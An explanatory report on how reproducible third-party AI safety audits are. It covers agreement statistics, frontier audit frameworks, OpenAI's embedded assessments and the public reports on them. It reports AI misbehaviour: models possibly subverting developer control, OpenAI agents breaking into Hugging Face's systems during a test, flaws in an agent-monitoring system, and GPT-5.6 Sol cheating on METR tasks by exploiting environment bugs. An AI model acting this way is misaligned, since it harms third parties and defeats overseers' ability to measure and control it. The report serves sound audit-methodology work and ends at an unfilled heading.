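# Reproducibility of third-party AI safety audits that combine checklists with auditor judgement

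## What it means for an audit to be reproducible

In a third-party AI safety audit, a body that is neither the AI company nor its customer assesses the company or its systems against stated criteria. Such audits are useful to buyers and regulators, who cannot check most safety claims themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They include both verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power a training run used), and evaluation, which is measuring or characterising a system or the organisation that runs it. They write about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

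An audit of this kind usually combines a checklist with the auditor's judgement. A fixed item is a checklist entry whose wording and answer options are set before the audit starts. Auditor judgement is whatever the auditor decides for themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods and change the scope as problems emerge. They worry that auditing could otherwise become box-ticking. But a second, equally qualified auditor might use that freedom differently and reach a different result, in which case the company's verdict depends partly on who did the audit.

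### One imagined audit

Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a new model. An outside auditor has to check the release against the developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks. The checklist has 100 items, among them these:

- Did the developer test the model for help with biological weapons before release? (yes / no)
- Did the developer publish the test report? (yes / no)
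- Are the safeguards against misuse adequate? (yes / no)

All of these items have a fixed format. The question about publication requires almost no judgement, since the auditor only has to check whether the report is on the company's website. The question about adequacy has the same two boxes, but the answer depends almost entirely on the auditor's judgement.

Auditors use judgement at four points. Before scoring anything, they have to choose their evidence. They can take the developer's test logs as they stand, spend a week attacking the model's filters, or interview the engineers who built the filters, but they rarely have time for all three.

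Auditors can also interpret the same checklist item differently. Suppose the developer ran the biological-weapons test on an early version of the model, then trained it for two more weeks. Asked whether the model was tested, one auditor answers yes because the test took place. Another answers no because they take "the model" to mean the version that customers will get. The wording allows both answers, so the auditors can disagree without either being careless.

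Auditors also have to judge severity. If 3 attacks out of 200 get past the filter, one auditor might call the finding minor because the model revealed nothing that isn't in a textbook. Another might call it major because a real attacker can keep trying. Finally, someone has to turn 94 passes and 6 failures into an overall verdict.

A regulator could set a rule for that last step, for instance that a single major finding fails the whole audit. The verdict would then be mechanical, but it would depend far more on the severity rating, which is still a judgement.

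### Agreeing and being right

An audit is reproducible if a different qualified auditor reaches the same result, and repeatable if the same auditor reaches it again under the same conditions. An auditor who accepts tests run on early versions of a model will probably accept them again next month, but that doesn't show whether a colleague would accept them.

The terms vary between fields. *Reliability and Validity*, a textbook chapter on the analysis of texts, uses the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff's term "stability" for one person's consistency over repeated codings. Krippendorff ranks stability as the weakest form of reliability and accuracy as the strongest. *Reliability in unobtrusive research*, another textbook chapter, defines accuracy as agreement with an existing standard.

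The matching idea for audits is validity, or whether the result is correct. This is different from whether auditors agree on the result, and the imagined audit shows how one can be true without the other.

Auditors can agree on a result that is wrong. For example, an engineer might mislabel a file, so that the developer's log incorrectly lists the release version as the one used in the biological-weapons test. Two auditors who relied on that log would both pass the item, and so would ten more.

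Now suppose one of them distrusts the label, asks for the technical fingerprint of the file the developer tested, and finds that it doesn't match the release version. This auditor correctly fails the item while the colleague passes it, so they no longer agree.

The usual way to reduce disagreement is calibration, training in which auditors score the same examples and settle their differences before or during real audits. Calibration would help here if it led the group to adopt the fingerprint check, but if the group decided that logs are good enough, the auditors would agree more and the audits would get worse.

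Shared error is hard to study in real audits because nobody has a list of the correct answers. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by asking more than 300 people to judge the lengths of bars on a screen, which the researchers had programmed and so knew. When the bars were easiest to tell apart, pairs of raters agreed about 84% of the time and almost never on a wrong answer. At the hardest setting they agreed 52% of the time, but the paper's figures imply that about 19 in every 100 pairs chose the same wrong answer, which is more than a third of the agreement. Judging bars is very different from judging safeguards, but the result is worrying for audits because the items that most need judgement tend to be the hard ones.

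Auditors have some ways to check their findings without knowing the correct answers. An incident after release may show that a safeguard was weaker than the audit found. A back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of part of an audit, can catch errors sooner. A back-check can also be wrong, and it helps only if it does not rely on the evidence that misled the original auditor.

### Same records or same site

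Two kinds of comparison measure how far auditors agree. In a same-record comparison, several auditors score identical documents or data. In a same-site comparison, several auditors visit or test the same object, and each gathers their own evidence.

Giving every auditor the same file takes little effort and isolates what they do with evidence once they have it. It can show whether auditors interpret an item, rate severity or reach a verdict differently. Because someone has already decided what goes into the file, it misses differences in what auditors would have requested, such as whether each would have asked for the fingerprint.

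*Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016) studied hospital inspectors in England and defined reproducibility as different inspectors reaching the same conclusions when they have the same evidence. The researchers asked inspectors to rate ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports. They also watched real inspections, where inspectors largely gathered evidence alone or in pairs and so could gather different evidence. Agreement on written extracts will therefore often overstate how reproducible an inspection system is, though not always, since a short extract can also lack context that would have settled a doubt.

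A same-site comparison comes closer to showing what a different auditor would have concluded, which is what readers of an audit care about. Everything that can vary does vary, which makes differences hard to interpret. When two auditors return different results, they may have seen different things or judged the same things differently, and the results alone don't show which.

The audited system may also have changed between audits. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), Wongpakaran and colleagues had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders in 67 patients, with four to six weeks between the two interviews. A difference between the two diagnoses could come from the clinicians or from a change in the patient. AI products can change faster than patients do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading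 in some respects within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. Two audits a month apart may therefore be audits of different systems, unless the developer keeps a frozen copy for both.

Researchers can combine the designs by having two auditors each gather and score evidence, then swap files and score each other's. If the auditors agree on the score for each file but the two files get different scores, the difference comes from the evidence they chose. If they give the same file different scores, the difference comes from their judgement.

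### Three sources of variation

Disagreement between auditors has at least three sources, and they call for different remedies.

Strictness is an auditor's general tendency to record more or fewer failures than colleagues do. When two auditors differ in strictness, the stricter one records the failure on most of the checklist items where they disagree. An organisation that knows its auditors' tendencies can rotate them between companies or adjust the totals.

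When auditors interpret particular items differently, their disagreements cluster on those items. Two auditors may agree on 95 items and disagree on the 5 that mention "the model", because only one of them counts early versions as part of it. They may still report the same total number of failures, if a strict reading of one item offsets a lenient reading of another. Adjusting the totals doesn't fix this. Somebody has to rewrite the items or get the auditors to agree on what they mean.

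The same auditor can also score the same evidence differently from one day to the next, because of tiredness or the influence of the previous case. A single round of scoring by two auditors cannot separate this variation from disagreement between them, so the design has to include repeat scoring. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of hip and knee prosthesis scans, compared three readers with one another and also compared first readings with second readings.

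Repeat scoring matters because it shows the limit of what calibration can achieve. If an auditor changes 5 answers in 100 on a second look only because their scoring is inconsistent, two auditors with identical standards and the same inconsistency would also differ on about 5 answers in 100. Discussing what the items mean would not remove those differences, but clearer evidence might, as might having several auditors score each item and taking the majority answer.

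### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of decisions on which two auditors give the same answer. With two possible answers, pass and fail, it is

P = (items both pass + items both fail) / all items

The weakness of P is that some agreement would occur anyway. Two auditors who tossed coins instead of looking would agree on half the items. Chance-corrected agreement tries to take that part out. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both do it with the same formula,

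coefficient = (P − E) / (1 − E)

where E is the agreement to expect from chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two differ only in how they calculate E:

- For kappa, E = (A's pass share × B's pass share) + (A's fail share × B's fail share).
- For AC1, E = 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average of the two auditors' pass shares.

Return to the imagined audit and let two auditors, A and B, score all 100 items.

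| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 90 + 2 = 92 of the 100 items, so the observed agreement, P, is 0.92. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91. The same answers therefore show poor agreement by kappa but excellent agreement by AC1.

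Kappa and AC1 differ because they compare the same disagreements with different benchmarks. A and B disagreed on 8 items. Kappa's benchmark is the number of disagreements expected if two people each assigned 6 failures at random, which is about 11. Kappa is low because 8 is not much lower than 11. AC1 uses a benchmark of about 89, so 8 disagreements reduce it only slightly.

Kappa and AC1 are equal when failures are as common as passes, because both formulas then set chance agreement at one half. Gwet's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives a nearly balanced example with 75% agreement, where kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50. As failures become rarer, kappa's chance term rises towards 1 while AC1's falls towards 0. Audits of competent organisations are at that end of the range, because most items pass.

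This happens with real data. In the study by Wongpakaran and colleagues, one pair of clinicians saw ten patients and agreed that nine did not have dependent personality disorder, but only one of them diagnosed it in the tenth. Their agreement was 90%, with an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of zero. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026) reports 92.3% agreement between two doctors, a kappa of 0.169 and an AC1 of 0.916, which is close to the worked example.

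Researchers still disagree about whether kappa or AC1 deserves more trust because they define "chance" differently. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term is a probability of agreement only if the two sets of ratings are independent of each other. Two competent auditors' ratings of the same company are not independent in that sense. AC1 is instead based on the assumption that raters guess only when they are unsure. Wongpakaran and colleagues conclude that AC1 is superior, partly because it stays close to percentage agreement when a condition is rare. However, Gwet co-wrote that paper, and staying close to percentage agreement is a property of the formula that doesn't show the formula is right.

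The bar experiment by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence because it had an independent benchmark. The researchers estimated chance agreement from shared errors and subtracted it from observed agreement. In the most skewed condition, where answers split 99 to 1, this benchmark averaged 0.56, while AC1 averaged 0.62 and kappa 0.04. AC1 also came closest to the benchmark on average across all conditions, though percentage agreement was best at ranking the rating sessions by reliability. This is strong evidence against kappa when answers are skewed, but it comes from a single artificial task, and the researchers call for more experiments.

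Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of observers, tolerates missing ratings and handles both ordered scales and unordered categories (*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, 2021). If auditors rate the severity of findings as none, minor or major, alpha can count "none" against "major" as a bigger disagreement than "minor" against "major". Boyd and colleagues chose it because they had many inspectors and a four-step rating. For two auditors and a pass or fail rating, alpha is almost the same as kappa. It is also about 0.29 in the worked example, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare failures.

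Verbal labels add to the confusion. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect", so the agreement between A and B would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says the labels are inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

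### Why the raw counts matter

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend always using AC1, after a study in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. When the evaluators judged whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, agreement was 84.2%, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881.

AC1 is higher than the raw percentage in those figures, which is odd because correcting for chance can only lower agreement. This is probably because the raw percentage counts the trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57, or 84.2%), whereas the coefficients use agreement between pairs of evaluators, which is about 89%. Readers can work this out only because the paper reports how often each evaluator used each category.

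The advice is too simple in any case. The table below shows four invented audits of 100 items each, with the worked example in the top row. Percentage agreement is 92% in all four.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Failures as common as passes | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| No failure in common | 92 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
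| A much stricter than B | 90 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

In the audit where A and B find no failure in common, AC1 does not reflect their disagreement and is slightly higher, to three decimal places, than in the worked example. Kappa drops below zero, so it is the better warning for anyone who reads audits to find out what is broken.

Kappa can also fail to reflect a large difference in strictness between auditors. If A reports 10 failures and B reports 2, the difference could easily decide whether the developer passes, but AC1 stays the same and kappa rises slightly.

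The four counts show all of this directly. In the worked example, they also show that when one auditor fails an item, the other fails it too in only 2 of 6 cases, a figure neither coefficient gives. Separate counts for each item would be more informative, because readers could use them to tell a strict auditor from an ambiguous question.

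## Independent assessments inside frontier AI developers

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, an arrangement known in the field as "embedded" assessment. Embedded assessors can see far more than the public product, so two of them can more easily choose different evidence. Ten months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had set out how a full audit of a frontier developer should run. Their proposal shows which parts of the work a second auditor could repeat.

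### A standard process with free choices inside it

The process starts from predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, security and sound risk management. Auditors would draw these from regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments, and experts would write new ones for risks that these sources don't cover. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted set of criteria is yet detailed enough to audit against. Existing laws contain few substantive standards because they generally only require a developer to have some kind of safety policy. Auditors today therefore have to rely heavily on the company's own policy and decide how to interpret each vague sentence in it.

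The audit then follows the same steps each time: agreeing the scope, getting access, gathering evidence, analysing it, verifying it, monitoring for later changes and reporting. Within those steps, auditors define the metrics, choose how to draw out the behaviour they are testing for, decide what counts as success or failure, and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. This freedom is meant to stop companies from picking the tests themselves or keeping the scope so narrow that they meet their commitments only on paper. That is a good reason, but it means the standard process fixes the order of the work and leaves most of the judgement to the auditor.

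Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which an auditor writes down the questions, metrics and success criteria before seeing any results. This stops auditors from changing the criteria afterwards, but two auditors can still choose different ones. In the imagined audit, 3 attacks out of 200 got past the filter, a rate of 1.5%. The safeguard would fail if the auditor had registered a limit of 1% and pass if the limit were 2%, even though both auditors would have followed their protocols exactly.

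Pre-registration is also hard to combine with the freedom to change scope, because an auditor who follows up a surprise has no registered test for it. Auditors would have to separate planned tests from improvised ones in the report. If they filed their protocols with a regulator, though, the regulator could find some of the disagreement with little effort by comparing the protocols' limits before anyone ran a test.

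Under the proposal, auditors should record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning so that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. Techniques unique to one auditor are exempt. However, repeating the steps is a fairly weak test, because it would confirm that the original auditor followed them but miss anything that auditor overlooked. For example, if the original auditor never asked for the technical fingerprint of the tested file, a colleague who follows the record won't ask for it either.

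What an auditor decides to examine matters a great deal in a company that runs many systems at once. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole company that an auditor draws from one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the well-behaved public product and misses a riskier internal model.
- The company changes its filters or tools, so the audited configuration no longer matches the one in use.
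- Each component is safe alone, but the assembled system is not.
- The public interface is secure, but the servers that hold the model are not.

Two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about a company because they examined different parts of it, even if each describes their part accurately. If both examine the flagship product, they will probably agree, but their conclusion may not be true of the company as a whole.

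### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should also state how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's statements, plus tests of one system from outside | $300,000 to $600,000 |
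| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Mostly direct evidence, including internal documents, sample logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any process | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

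*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

These levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how often a second auditor would share it. Higher assurance may come with lower agreement. At AAL-1, auditors accept most company statements and have a few weeks to test one system, so they have little opportunity to disagree. They would tend to agree even when the statements are false. At AAL-2, the auditor chooses which of the company's own tests to reproduce, which attacks to try during lengthy testing, and which staff to interview from several departments. Such an audit is more likely to find problems, but two auditors are also more likely to find different ones. This is an inference from the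 design of the levels, and only paired audits could confirm it.

AAL-4 is the level that requires independent repetition, by several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, so something that misled one team would not automatically mislead the others. AAL-3 also involves several auditors, but a lead auditor can divide the work among specialists, and specialists who examine different things cannot confirm one another's findings.

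### Box-ticking and opinion shopping

Brundage and colleagues worry that overly rigid standards could turn auditing into a "checkbox exercise" that misses the real risks. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to represent. Standards bodies also take years to update a standard, while AI capabilities change within months. They also worry that if standards are too flexible, auditors can cut corners and companies can shop around for a favourable opinion.

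Opinion shopping is largely a reproducibility problem, because a company gains from choosing its auditor only if it can predict which auditors will be more lenient. Measuring how much auditors differ in strictness would therefore show how much a company could gain this way.

One proposal is to keep the goals of an audit general and durable while the practices change. A new body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, would oversee the auditors. General goals stay useful longer than detailed checklists, but they leave more to interpretation, so auditors would agree with each other less. The oversight body would have to restore that agreement by checking auditors' work.

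Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to test whether audits are reproducible. They list inter-rater reliability as a measure of audit quality and define it as whether auditors come to similar conclusions given the same evidence, which calls for a same-record comparison. They also suggest that a separate auditor with equivalent access could re-perform an audit, which would be a same-site comparison. They leave the details to later policy work.

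On their cost estimates, repeating one in ten AAL-1 audits would add about 10% to the total bill. A single repeat gives only one pair of overall verdicts, which is almost no information, but on a checklist like the one in the imagined audit it would give 100 pairs of answers. Whoever runs the repeat should therefore compare the audits item by item. It would cost even less to have a second auditor rescore the original auditor's file, because that skips the testing.

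### What OpenAI's assessors will examine

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. All four are research organisations that study the safety of AI models. METR has two tasks and the others have one each.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
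| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, to find and help fix unwanted behaviour |
| METR (alignment) | Look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed |
| METR (monitoring) | Check whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour |
| Transluce | Review the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training |

"Alignment" here means that a model does what its developers intend.

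Apollo's task is the closest to a checklist. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The central concept is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to defeat the measures that keep it (or its successors) aligned and under control. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. In short, they are:

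- Training gave models no incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds an assessment around safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Each claim is almost a fixed checklist item, so a second assessor could assess the same claims and reach comparable answers.

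The answers would still depend on how much each assessor tested. Suppose one team runs 500 test scenarios, sees no subversion and upholds the claim that strong tests do not elicit it. Another team runs 5,000, sees subversion 4 times and rejects the claim. The two results are compatible despite the opposite verdicts, because if the true rate is 4 in 5,000, a team that runs 500 scenarios would see no subversion about two times in three. To get comparable verdicts, the teams would have to agree on how much to test, or report rates instead of a yes or no.

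According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR's two assessments focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In the alignment assessment, METR can decide what to investigate and how to test the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend this freedom, but another team with the same freedom might investigate something else. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of the monitoring assessment in November.

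Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. The tests look for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

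Goodfire's work is closer to joint research than to an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, to help them monitor and debug training, though ITPro reports that Goodfire will also publish its findings.

The pilots only partly match the assurance levels. Transluce's six-week pilot is typical of AAL-1 in length, but Transluce will also read OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and Brundage and colleagues place access to those at AAL-2. Apollo's four-month pilot would suit AAL-2 in length, but it covers only one type of risk.

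### Whether any two assessors overlap

Each assessor has a different question, although some of the questions are similar. Apollo and METR will both examine whether OpenAI would notice a model misbehaving, but Apollo will focus on subversion and METR on dangerous behaviour more broadly. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will also learn something about it by looking for behaviour the tests missed.

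If Transluce found the tests thorough and METR then found a serious behaviour that the tests had missed, METR's result would be evidence against Transluce's finding. This would be a useful check on validity, but it would not measure agreement, which requires two assessors to answer the same question about the same model.

Dividing the work makes sense in a first phase, since four teams studying different problems will probably find more than four teams studying one. But OpenAI could add a small overlap with little extra work. Apollo might classify a few hundred transcripts of model behaviour as subversion or not, and Transluce, which will have access to many transcripts anyway, could classify the same ones without seeing Apollo's answers. The numbers of transcripts classified as subversion by both, by neither, by only Apollo and by only Transluce would show how often the two organisations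 mean the same thing by the word.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. It asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. It also asks that these organisations cover a range of risk areas. The two requests are in some tension, because evaluators who each take a different area have few conclusions to compare.

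GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that every developer's embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. If assessors at several companies worked on the same three areas, they could at least exchange files and score each other's evidence.

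### Access and publication

Even if two assessors answered the same question, they might disagree because they had different access. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but Infobae reports that this access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI.

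Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

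Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has set different terms for each of them. The article is about independence, but both points also matter for reproducibility. Different terms make disagreements between assessors hard to interpret.

The company's control over evidence is a problem even when assessors agree. Apollo can interview only staff OpenAI has approved. A second team interviewing the same people would probably hear the same account and could miss the same problem, as with the mislabelled log in the imagined audit. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing, but the employees most likely to do that may not be approved.

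The publication terms limit what outsiders can check. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

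Anyone rescoring these assessments from the public reports would therefore lack part of the evidence. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings and could ask another assessor to review them, but this would only compare two assessors' judgements of the same record.

Both assessors can at least explain the limits publicly. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 covers who the evaluators are, what they examined, the limits on their access, what they could not publish, and conflicts of interest such as financial dependence on the developer. A reader who had this information for two assessments could tell whether the assessors had comparable evidence, and so whether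 a difference between their conclusions is meaningful.

### The Hugging Face investigation and the monitoring review

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI published its own report, and three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, also investigated on OpenAI's premises.

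Three organisations looked into the incident, but the METR and Redwood researchers worked as one team, so their findings are not two independent opinions. According to Mother Jones, they spent two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. They probably relied on much of the same material as OpenAI's own investigators, which could partly explain any conclusions the two teams share.

The team had so much material to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Relying on agents adds another source of variation, since two teams with the same standards could still get different summaries of the same logs.

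The team could easily measure how much AI analysis varies by running the same analysis on the same logs several times and counting how many findings appear in every run. A finding that appears every time could still be wrong, so people would also have to check a random sample of findings by hand.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

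It would now be hard to test whether another team would have found the same flaws. The findings apply to the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. If a new team found nothing, that may be because the repairs worked. METR's planned monitoring assessment will follow up its own work on a different version of the system, so comparing the two would give better evidence of OpenAI's progress than of whether auditors agree.

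Other audits will also be hard to reproduce if companies fix flaws before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for such fixes, and Brundage and colleagues also expect them. Fixing flaws early is good for safety, but a second auditor can test the original findings only if the company first saves an unchanged copy of the system.

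### External auditors under the White House accord

More audits are likely soon. In late September 2026 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on oversight of their AI models. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the November assessments support its commitments under the accord.

Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce by 31 December a plan for technical controls that monitor the alignment of models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Sputnik is a Russian state news outlet, but it quotes a White House statement issued after a meeting with the companies in December.

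On this timetable, companies could hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready. Auditors who start work immediately will have to use their own criteria, and six companies could end up with six different sets. Even once the standards are ready, they may not do much to make auditors agree. A standard for internal controls specifies what a company should have in place, such as a system that monitors its agents. Auditors still have to decide how much evidence they need to accept that the system works, and they are likely to differ on that.

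LAist's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. A legal requirement could include a fairly inexpensive test of whether auditors agree. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. When a company changes auditors, a regulator could have the old and new auditors assess the same systems during the same quarter and submit their answers separately.

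## Tests of AI models by different teams

Technical tests of AI models depend on human judgement, although they seem easier to reproduce than interviews or document reviews because software runs the tasks and counts the successes. Somebody has to decide what counts as a success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, that decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

### Three results from one test

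METR expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a person needs, that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWEEK, 2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

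METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%. It gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times of the human testers who completed it, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. Leaving out the testers who failed or gave up probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, since those people might have needed the longest.

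GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of its runs. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
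|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

How METR treats cheating matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if METR discards the runs with cheating. A 16-hour task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

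METR calls none of its three figures robust. The highest is far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that figure extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure follows the standard method but depends on METR having detected the cheating, because any it missed still counts as success. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

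A second team with the same tasks could therefore differ from METR in which runs it classifies as cheating and how it treats them. A rule agreed before the test would settle how to treat these runs, but classifying them is harder to standardise. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, which presumably helped it to spot cheating. A team without that access might miss some of these runs and report a longer time horizon. METR does not report how often two reviewers agreed on whether a run was cheating, although this would be easy to measure by giving both the same transcripts.

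The confidence intervals show how uncertain each estimate is once METR has chosen a rule, so they don't cover these choices. The interval for the standard method excludes both of the other estimates. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, a much narrower spread than that of the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

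METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Another team might well reach the same conclusion however it handled cheating, but if it relied on the same scores from OpenAI, its agreement would add little evidence.

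OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but two teams working under such terms could disagree without the public finding out.

### Blind auditing games

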